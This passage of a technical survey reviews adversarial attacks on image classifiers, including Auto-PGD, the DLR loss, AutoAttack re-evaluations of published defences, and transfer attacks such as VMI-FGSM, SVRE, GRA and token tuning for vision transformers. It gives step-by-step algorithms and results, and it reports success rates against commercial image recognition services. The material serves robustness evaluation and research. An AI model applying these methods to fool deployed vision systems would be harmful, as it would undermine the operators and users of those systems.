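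Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time. For each member, it estimates the smallest input change that would produce a wrong label and adds a step in that direction, scaled to stay within the perturbation limit. It keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The single model is also the ensemble's first member.

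| Architecture | Single model, PGD (%) | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss (%) | Ensemble, ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Every ensemble looked more robust than the single model under PGD but was less robust under ARC. Restarting PGD did not reveal this. For the ResNet-20 ensemble, a random start followed by ten restarts left 63.0% accuracy, slightly more than one run from the original image. Restarts select the change with the highest expected loss, which in an ensemble may not be the one that makes the most members misclassify the image.

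### A fixed step overshoots

PGD can also fail when the gradients are sound. A sign step moves each pixel by the full step length α, no matter how close the pixel already is to its best value.

If the loss for a single pixel peaks at a change of 2.7 on the 0–255 scale and falls off equally on both sides, PGD with ε = 8 and α = 2 never reaches the peak from the original value. It moves to 2, then to 4, then back to 2, and keeps alternating, so it never gets closer than 0.7 to the peak. Steps of 0.25 would get within 0.05, but they would take 11 iterations from the original value and 43 from a random start at −8. It is better to begin with large steps, then return to the best value so far and halve the step whenever progress stops. With steps of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the best values are then 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75.

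In a full image, many pixels stay at the edge of their range, while others oscillate like the one in the example. Each oscillation also changes the gradient for the remaining pixels.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained models, with step lengths from 2ε to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and even those did not give better results in the end. They conclude that the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

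### Confident models and the DLR loss

The second fault is in the loss function. A network computes a score zᵢ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong labels

If the model is almost certain of the true label, 1 − p_y and all the other pᵢ are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, it can still take a full-size step when the gradient is small, but not when the computer has rounded it to zero. For example, if the true label's score is 110 higher than any other, each wrong label has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use. The sign is then zero, and PGD does not move.

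A defence can cause this without becoming more robust. Multiplying all scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same but makes the model far more confident. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD barely affected it, but when they divided the scores by a constant before running the same attack, measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

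The Carlini–Wagner loss, the highest wrong score minus the true one, avoids the probabilities but still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not, the difference of logits ratio ("logit" is another word for score):

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 10 and the next two labels score 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8, or −0.375. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves it at −0.375. The loss lies between −1 and 0 as long as the model is right and becomes positive when a wrong label takes the lead. The denominator favours points where the second label catches up with the first while the third stays behind, which is what an attacker needs in order to change the decision.

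A targeted version aims for a particular wrong label t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ( z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ )/2 )

The fourth score keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is in third place. With the original denominator, that loss would equal −1 at every correctly classified point, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### Auto-PGD step by step

Auto-PGD, also by Croce and Hein, adjusts the step length as it runs. The user chooses only the number of iterations N.

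1. Set α = 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. At each later iteration, find where PGD would go next: zₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · s(gₜ) ).
3. Move three quarters of the way there and add a quarter of the previous move: xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + 0.75(zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if α stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
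6. After halving α, continue from the recorded best point.

The first step equals the diameter of the ball, so under ℓ∞ it can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The momentum term in step 3 matters most in early iterations, when steps are long and the direction would otherwise vary widely.

The first halving rule detects the oscillation in the one-pixel example, where only half the steps raise the loss. It can miss a longer cycle in which the loss rises slightly three times and then drops back, because exactly 75% of the steps count as successful. The second rule detects this cycle because the highest loss stays the same.

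The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 iterations therefore has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This schedule lets the attack explore widely for a long period before it refines its best result. Halving the step size α at every checkpoint would reduce it from 2ε to ε/128.

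Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. All attacks used the same number of iterations and restarts. Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. The table shows averages over all 43 models, and its fixed-step column gives results for PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the version that most often did best.

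| Loss | Fixed-step PGD (%) | Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| DLR | 50.5 | 48.5 |

On average, replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered robust accuracy by four to six points, while adaptive steps lowered it by only one or two. The Carlini–Wagner loss came close to DLR on average, but left accuracy up to 21 points higher on some models.

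Fixed-step PGD did better mainly on models for which a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask their gradients. With such long steps, PGD amounts to a loosely guided random search, which can work when the gradients are unreliable.

### AutoAttack and the retested defences

No single loss or step rule works on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with fixed settings for all models:

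- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy:** one run of 100 iterations.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR:** 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB:** a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine labels.
- **Square Attack:** a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters even when the attacks are about equally strong, because they may succeed on different images.

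Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The table shows some of the results, all given as robust accuracy in per cent. The budget is 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031 for CIFAR-10, and 0.3 for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

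| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
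| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04% under the repaired attacks. Ten restarts of plain PGD had already produced more than half of that drop, so the repairs added little on this model. Several newer defences with much higher published figures turned out to be less robust than this 2017 model.

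Croce and Hein used the level-sets model to demonstrate vanishing gradients. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, so an adaptive step does not help when the gradient is zero. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It came within 12 points of the best attack on every model, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump abruptly, which defeats all gradient attacks. Only Square Attack revealed how weak the defence was. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% was too high.

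Croce and Hein also ran nine tests of randomised defences. In three, they averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, as in EOT. In the other six, the models' randomness had little effect, so they did not average. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR in these tests. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true label after the first misclassification, which helps when the next random draw might reverse it.

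### Stopping when PGD repeats itself

Fixed-step PGD remains common, partly because it is simple, and its tendency to cycle can be used to decide when to stop it. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that each plain PGD step depends only on the current image. If the attack returns to an earlier image, it will therefore repeat the same sequence forever and cannot succeed. Their version stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. It also stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, a check that several popular attack libraries omit.

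Cycle detection was tested on 12 robust models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 iterations per image and α = ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without it on all 12. The number of gradient evaluations fell by 90–92% on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On the three CIFAR-10 models it fell by 46%, 95% and 96%. It fell by 96% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models but by less than 2% on the other two, because PGD rarely entered a cycle on them within 1,000 iterations. The attack ran up to 2% slower on those two because of the extra bookkeeping.

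The iteration totals imply that the ordinary PGD in this comparison also stopped on success, so cycle detection alone accounts for the saved iterations. Almost all of these were saved on images where the attack never succeeded. When PGD did succeed, it usually needed only two or three steps.

The guarantee of identical results holds only when the step size is fixed, there is no momentum, and the model is deterministic. It does not apply to Auto-PGD, because each update also depends on the previous one and on the current step size. It also does not apply to EOT or vr-IGSM, which draw new random samples at every step.

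Doldo and colleagues' second claim, that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, is doubtful. For a well-known 2019 CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled data, they report 69.4% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 62.0% under plain PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.7% with Auto-PGD for the same model, loss and budget, using fewer iterations. The difference of almost eight points between the two Auto-PGD results suggests a problem with how Doldo and colleagues ran the attack.

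In their other, more useful comparison, plain PGD came within one point of RobustBench's figures on all but one of the ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. Plain PGD is therefore a reasonable first test, but it can overstate robustness by several points.

### Watching the attack as it runs

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asks whether the path of a PGD attack reveals more than its end result. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained on unmodified images, and the other two with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 (pixels 0–1). For each model, Durgule recorded one 20-step attack from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The robust accuracies below come from separate attacks with three restarts.

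| Training | No attack (%) | PGD, ε = 0.1 (%) | PGD, ε = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

After 20 steps at ε = 0.1, the average loss was similar for the two adversarially trained models, at 0.388 and 0.440. This is to be expected, because the models were almost equally robust at that ε. Durgule concludes that the loss is a poor guide to robustness, but bases this on a comparison with the models' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8.4% and 68.2%.

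Durgule found that the number of steps before the first mistake separated the models most clearly. However, this measure overlaps with robust accuracy, since the images a model still classifies correctly through all 20 steps are the ones on which a single PGD run fails.

The results for gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. A model can apparently resist PGD even when its gradients change direction sharply between steps. Such changes can also be a symptom of gradient masking, as in the one-step adversarial training that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, which could have helped distinguish robustness from masking, and acknowledges that one dataset and one small network do not support general claims.

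### Current practice and RobustBench

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Athalye and colleagues also ask for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. For a randomised defence, this knowledge includes the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves. They advise against capping the attacker's computation, because slowing an attack does not make a model more robust.

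A weak adaptive attack can still miss a defence's flaws. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount that Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences in 2020, although most of the papers proposing those defences had included adaptive attacks.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this by restricting which models can enter their leaderboard. A model must in general have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. These rules exclude most of the designs that Athalye and colleagues broke. AutoAttack provides the standard score, and anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy known for each model, partly to discourage defences that merely adapt to AutoAttack.

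For models that meet these rules, AutoAttack seems to come close to matching more specialised attacks. In late 2020, RobustBench listed five CIFAR-10 models for which the authors' own attacks reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by at most 0.06 percentage points. The most robust model then had 65.87% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. In the list that accompanies the RobustBench software, whose newest entries date from 2024, the highest figure is 73.71%, for a very large network with 93.68% accuracy without an attack. The accuracy of an ordinary network on the same list falls from 94.78% without an attack to 0.00% under AutoAttack.

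## Variance tuning and variance-reduced ensemble attacks, 2021–2024

At every step, vr-IGSM averages the gradient over new noisy copies of the image and then discards the average. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, keep the average for one more step and use it to correct the next gradient. They add this correction to MI-FGSM, the momentum version of I-FGSM, and call the result VMI-FGSM.

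### The VMI-FGSM loop

The correction comes from comparing the gradient at an image x with the mean gradient at N random neighbours:

V(x) = (1/N) · [ ∇J(x + r₁, y) + … + ∇J(x + r_N, y) ] − ∇J(x, y)

Each rᵢ changes every pixel value by an independent random amount between −βε and βε. V(x), which Wang and He call the "gradient variance", is a difference between two gradients, so its entry for each pixel value can be negative, unlike a statistical variance.

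The attack then runs as follows:

1. Set α = ε/T, x₀ = x, g₀ = 0 and v₀ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, ĝ = ∇J(xₜ, y).
3. Add the correction from the previous step and update the running sum: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (ĝ + vₜ) / ‖ĝ + vₜ‖₁.
4. Draw N neighbours of xₜ and store the new correction, vₜ₊₁ = V(xₜ).
5. Move to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has taken T steps.

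Wang and He use ε = 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, T = 10, α = 1.6, μ = 1, N = 20 and β = 1.5. A neighbour's pixel values therefore differ from the image's by up to 24, with a standard deviation of about 13.9, close to the 15 usually used for the noise in vr-IGSM.

Each step takes 21 gradient evaluations, one at the image and 20 at its neighbours, so a ten-step run takes 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The attack never uses the correction computed in the final step, so an implementation could skip those 20 evaluations and use 190. The first step has no correction, so with T = 1 the attack is plain FGSM, whereas vr-IGSM has a useful one-step version.

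The same correction works with other iterated attacks. NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM that computes its gradient at xₜ + αμgₜ, where momentum is about to carry the image. Adding variance tuning to NI-FGSM gives VNI-FGSM.

### What the corrected gradient estimates

Let Ḡ(x) be the mean gradient over the neighbours of x. The correction at step t is Ḡ(xₜ₋₁) − ∇J(xₜ₋₁), so the corrected gradient is

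∇J(xₜ) + vₜ = Ḡ(xₜ₋₁) + [ ∇J(xₜ) − ∇J(xₜ₋₁) ]

This is the neighbourhood mean at the previous image plus the change in the raw gradient since then. If the neighbourhood mean changes by about as much as the raw gradient, the result is close to Ḡ(xₜ), the smoothed gradient that vr-IGSM computes directly.

The loss J(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), used earlier to illustrate vr-IGSM, shows how this works. At x = 0.157 the raw gradient is −1 and the smoothed gradient is 0.73, so the correction is 1.73. The first step has no correction yet, so it follows the raw gradient left and, with a step size of 0.02, reaches x = 0.137. The raw gradient there is −0.84. Adding 1.73 gives 0.89, which has the correct sign and is close to the true smoothed gradient of 0.75.

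The estimate can also be worse than no correction. Suppose the attack moves from 0.314, at the steepest part of a ripple, to 0.471, half a ripple further on. The raw gradient falls from 3 to −1, while the smoothed gradient falls from 1.27 to 0.73. The correction stored at the first point is −1.73, which turns −1 into −2.73. In general, apart from sampling error, the estimate is off by the change in the ripple's contribution to the gradient between the two points.

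### Control variates

Statisticians know this kind of correction as a control variate. To estimate the mean of a random quantity X, they take a related quantity Y whose mean they already know, and adjust each draw of X according to how far Y landed from its own mean:

X* = X − c · (Y − E[Y])

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* that the control variate estimate X − c(Y − E[Y]) has the same mean as X for any coefficient c. Its variance is lowest when c = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y). The variance is then (1 − ρ²)Var(X), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

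If the coefficient c is fixed at 1, the variance of the estimate is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), as *Tracking the gradients using the Hessian* (2017) explains. When X and Y have equal variances, this is lower than the variance of X only if their correlation is above one half. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. At 0.3, it rises to 140%, although the best choice of c would lower it to 91%.

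VMI-FGSM fits this formula with c = 1. X is the gradient at the current image, Y is the gradient at the previous image, and the mean gradient over the previous image's neighbourhood replaces E[Y].

However, VMI-FGSM's correction matches a control variate only in form. In a true control variate, the same random draw determines both X and Y. VMI-FGSM takes both gradients at images without added noise, so neither is random, and the guarantee of a correct mean does not apply. The correction helps only if the raw gradient's deviation from its neighbourhood mean persists from one step to the next. This is plausible because the ℓ2 length of a step is only about a ninth of the distance from the image to a typical neighbour, but Wang and He did not measure whether the deviation persists.

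The idea came to adversarial attacks from methods for training networks. Training usually estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which makes it noisy. Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), which Johnson and Zhang introduced in 2013, occasionally saves a copy of the weights and computes that copy's gradient over the whole dataset. It then corrects each new gradient:

∇fᵢ(θ) − [ ∇fᵢ(θ_old) − ∇f(θ_old) ]

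Here fᵢ is the loss on the current examples, f is the loss on the whole dataset, and θ_old is the saved copy. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) identifies the term in brackets as a control variate.

SVRG has worked less well for deep networks than for simple models, because the saved copy goes out of date. When Yin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, SVRG lowered gradient variance for the first five epochs and then raised it above that of ordinary training. The best coefficient for the correction stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one. VMI-FGSM uses a coefficient of 1 on much deeper networks. It refreshes its correction at every step, which should help, but a smaller coefficient, which Wang and He did not try, might still work better.

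They say their method differs from methods such as SVRG in three ways: it aims for transfer instead of faster convergence, it samples around the input instead of across a training set, and its correction can be added to several existing attacks. They compare making an adversarial example to training a network, with the image as the weights and the source model as the training data, so that transfer to another model corresponds to good performance on new data.

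### Results on ImageNet

Wang and He tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that almost all the models classified correctly. The table shows success rates with Inception v3 as the source model and ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0–255.

| Target | MI-FGSM (%) | VMI-FGSM (%) | NI-FGSM (%) | VNI-FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 43.6 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 76.5 |
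| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.4 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 41.3 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 13.1 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 35.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 6.2 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 18.8 |

Variance tuning more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against the adversarially trained models without weakening the white-box attack. NI-FGSM's lookahead step helped only against normally trained models. Across 24 pairings of the four source models with different target models, VMI-FGSM's success rate was 11 to 28 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's, with an average gain of about 21.

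Two further experiments varied β and N, again with Inception v3 as the source. With N fixed at 20, even β = 0.2, which limits the noise to 3.2 per pixel value, improved transfer considerably. Success against ordinary models peaked at β = 1.5 but was still rising there against adversarially trained models, so the usual setting of β = 1.5 is a compromise. With β fixed at 1.5, most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours, and transfer improved only slowly as more were added. The white-box success rate was 100% at every setting.

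Variance tuning also helped when combined with three common methods for improving transfer: randomly resizing and padding the image (DIM), blurring the gradient to imitate shifted copies of the image (TIM), and averaging gradients over copies with scaled-down pixel values (SIM). With all three added, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 85.4% to 88.6% against Inception v4. The gain was larger against the adversarially trained Inception v3, from 64.1% to 78.6%.

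### The cost and the missing baseline

These comparisons hold the number of steps fixed, so VMI-FGSM uses 21 times as many gradient evaluations as MI-FGSM. More steps would probably not have helped MI-FGSM, because its adversarial examples tend to transfer less well after long runs. A fairer comparison would be with another averaging method that uses the same amount of computation.

vr-IGSM with momentum is the obvious candidate. It had existed for three years, samples a neighbourhood of nearly the same size and needs 20 gradient evaluations per step instead of 21. Wang and He neither cite nor test it. Their results therefore show that information from neighbouring points improves transfer, which Wu and colleagues had already found in 2018. They do not show whether correcting the gradient with an earlier average works better than using the current average directly.

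The paper also has some inconsistent figures. In a test on nine defences, using examples made on Inception v3 with all three image changes, the text gives average success rates of 66.5% for VMI-FGSM and 67.0% for VNI-FGSM, but the table gives 69.6% and 70.0%. The nine individual results average to the table's figures, so the text is probably out of date. Either way, the gains over the attacks without variance tuning are about 13 and 17 points. The abstract also reports an improvement of 85.1% for attacks made on four source models at once, but 85.1% is the success rate of the best earlier attack. VNI-FGSM reached 90.1%, an improvement of 5 points.

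### Variance across the models of an ensemble

In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that averaging the outputs of several source models ignores how much the models disagree, which makes the attack overfit to the ensemble. For a sample image, they found very low cosine similarity between the signs of different models' gradients.

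Their attack, SVRE, applies the SVRG formula with source models in place of training examples. Each step of the attack contains an inner loop that explores ahead of the current image:

1. Compute the ensemble's gradient g_ens at the current image xₜ.
2. Start a temporary image at xₜ.
3. Pick one of the K source models at random, say model k.
4. Compute its gradient at the temporary image z and correct it: g̃ = ∇Jₖ(z) − [ ∇Jₖ(xₜ) − g_ens ].
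5. Add g̃ to an inner running sum, move the temporary image along the sum's sign, and clip it to the norm ball.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the inner loop has run M times.
7. Add the inner sum to the attack's main running sum, discard the temporary image, and move xₜ one step along the sign of the main sum.

Suppose four models have derivatives of 3, 1, −1 and 1 for one pixel at xₜ, so the average is 1. The inner loop picks the third model, whose derivative has risen to −0.5 at the temporary image. The corrected value is −0.5 − (−1 − 1) = 1.5. The correction removes the model's difference from the average at xₜ but keeps the 0.5 increase in its derivative.

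This is closer to a real control variate than VMI-FGSM, because the same random choice of model determines both gradients. Xiong and colleagues describe g̃ as an unbiased estimate of the ensemble's gradient, which is true if the ensemble's loss is the average of the models' losses. In their experiments, however, they combined the models' output scores and computed the loss from the result. The gradient of that loss generally differs from the average of the models' gradients, so the estimate can be biased.

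The usual explanation for SVRG also applies only partly to SVRE. In training, SVRG reduces the noise from using only a few examples. Plain ensemble averaging uses every model at every step, so it has no such noise. SVRE introduces sampling noise by picking models at random, then removes part of it.

The inner loop may also help because it makes SVRE average gradients over distant points as well as over models. With four source models, Xiong and colleagues use 16 inner steps of 1.6 (pixels 0–255), so a pixel of the temporary image can move up to 25.6 if the norm ball allows it. The attack then moves the real image by 1.6, using gradients from those more distant points. Xiong and colleagues tested different values of M and different inner step lengths, but did not run the inner loop without the correction, so the separate effects of the loop and the correction remain unknown.

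### SVRE's gains over plain averaging

Xiong and colleagues combined SVRE with five existing attacks, using ε = 16/255 (pixels scaled to 0–1) and ten steps. The table gives average success rates on three groups of targets. For the ordinary models, they attacked each of four networks with examples made on the other three. For the other two groups, they made the examples on all four networks. The SVRE figures are averages over five runs.

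| Base attack | Ordinary models: plain / SVRE (%) | Adversarially trained models: plain / SVRE (%) | Nine defences: plain / SVRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8 / 79.0 | 22.4 / 34.1 | 29.4 / 40.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1 / 93.6 | 44.0 / 54.2 | 48.8 / 56.0 |
| TIM | 86.0 / 91.3 | 67.1 / 84.4 | 64.2 / 77.4 |
| TIM and DIM | 93.3 / 96.1 | 83.1 / 93.0 | 77.0 / 86.1 |
| TIM, DIM and SIM | 97.1 / 98.4 | 94.4 / 97.4 | 89.8 / 93.6 |

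SVRE beat plain averaging in every comparison, but by only one to four percentage points with the strongest base attack, which already succeeded about 90% of the time or more.

One step of SVRE on four models takes 36 gradient evaluations, four for the ensemble and two for each of the 16 inner steps. This is nine times as many as plain averaging, which takes four. Unlike Wang and He, Xiong and colleagues checked whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain. They ran the plain MI-FGSM ensemble attack for more steps, up to 360 gradient evaluations, as many as a ten-step SVRE run uses. Its success against unseen models gradually fell and remained well below SVRE's. This rules out longer runs as the explanation, but not other ways of using 360 evaluations.

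Wang and He instead applied VMI-FGSM to the same kind of ensemble, using four networks. This raised the average success rate against three adversarially trained models from 33.0% to 60.4%, a gain of about 27 points, compared with 10 for SVRE on MI-FGSM. However, VMI-FGSM needs about 840 gradient evaluations, more than twice as many as SVRE. The two experiments are also hard to compare because the success rates of their plain MI-FGSM attacks differed by 11 points against the same three models.

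### Weighting the neighbours by relevance

In 2023, Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected that VMI-FGSM's correction is one step out of date. Their gradient relevance attack (GRA) samples neighbours around the current image instead. It then mixes the image's own gradient G with the neighbours' mean gradient Ḡ according to their cosine similarity s:

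W = s · G + (1 − s) · Ḡ

The attack mostly keeps G when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and relies more on the mean when they differ widely. W then replaces the raw gradient in MI-FGSM.

The formula can be rewritten as W = Ḡ + s · (G − Ḡ), where G − Ḡ is the local variation in the gradient and s is the fraction of it that the attack keeps. Fixing s at 1 would give MI-FGSM, and fixing it at 0 would give vr-IGSM with momentum, apart from the shape of the noise. GRA returns to the direct average of 2018 and adds back some of the raw gradient when it agrees with the average.

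Zhu and colleagues also shorten the steps of pixels that keep changing direction. They had noticed that ten-step attacks with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale changed pixels by only 10 to 11 on average. In the two attacks they examined, more than half of the signs were still changing between steps at the end. GRA multiplies a pixel's step length by 0.94 each time its direction reverses, so five reversals cut a step of 1.6 to about 1.17. Auto-PGD deals with a similar problem by halving the step for the whole image.

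With Inception v3 as the source model, GRA had a success rate of 87.1% against Inception v4, compared with 71.7% for VMI-FGSM. Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, GRA's rate was 58.8% and VMI-FGSM's was 32.8%. With only five neighbours per step, or about 60 gradient evaluations in total, GRA succeeded 78.1% of the time against Inception v4, slightly more often than VNI-FGSM with 20 neighbours (76.5%).

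The weighting may not account for all of GRA's improvement. GRA samples a much wider neighbourhood, with β = 3.5, so neighbours can differ by up to 56 per pixel value. VMI-FGSM stayed at β = 1.5, although Wang and He had found that a wider neighbourhood helps against adversarially trained models. Zhu and colleagues probably copied the VMI-FGSM success rates from Wang and He instead of running the attack again, because the rates match to the last decimal for every pair of models even though the attack uses random neighbours. They also did not compare GRA with a plain neighbourhood average, which would have shown what the weights add.

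Weighting each neighbour separately did slightly worse than weighting the mean. With Inception v3 as the source model, the average success rate over seven models was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for weighting the mean. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the individual weights tie the adversarial example too closely to local details of the source model.

In a test with 150 examples made on four source models at once, GRA also fooled two commercial image recognition services, Tencent Cloud 68.7% of the time and Baidu AI Cloud 64.8% of the time. Both rates were about 11 points higher than those of VNI-FGSM. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample is small, and the services may have changed since.

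### Variance inside a vision transformer

In 2024, Ming, Ren and colleagues introduced adaptive token tuning (ATT) in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*. ATT changes the gradient as it passes back through the source model, whereas the attacks above change only how they use the model's input gradient. It works on vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer of the network exchanges information between tokens, a process called attention, and then processes each token separately.

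During the backward pass, each token in each layer has its own gradient, and a few of these can be much larger than the rest. An earlier attack, token gradient regularization (TGR), sets the largest ones to zero. Ming and colleagues argue that this also discards useful information, so they roughly halve them instead. In layer l, they multiply the largest token gradients by

γ + λ · ( 1 − √(Φₗ / Φₗ₊₁) )

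where Φₗ is the variance of the token gradients in that layer, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. The second term is meant to keep the variance similar from one layer to the next.

Ming and colleagues prove that shrinking the largest token gradient always lowers the variance, provided it stays well above the average. For example, if four tokens have gradients of 9, 1, 1 and 1, halving the largest lowers the variance from 12 to about 2.3.

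With λ this small, the term that compares layers has little effect. If one layer's variance is four times that of the next, the factor falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. A larger λ made the variance more even across layers but did not always improve transfer, so Ming and colleagues kept λ small. They acknowledge that no theory yet links lower gradient variance to better transfer.

ATT also reduces the gradient that flows through attention, and blocks it completely in the deeper layers of most of the tested models. The table shows average attack success rates with ε = 16 (on a 0–255 pixel scale) and ten steps. The transformer rows exclude the source model, and the convolutional rows cover seven networks, three of them adversarially trained.

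| Source | Targets | MI-FGSM (%) | VMI-FGSM (%) | TGR (%) | ATT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformers | 49.9 | 62.4 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Convolutional | 24.9 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 36.7 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| PiT-B | Convolutional | 25.6 | 39.5 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| CaiT-S/24 | Transformers | 70.1 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
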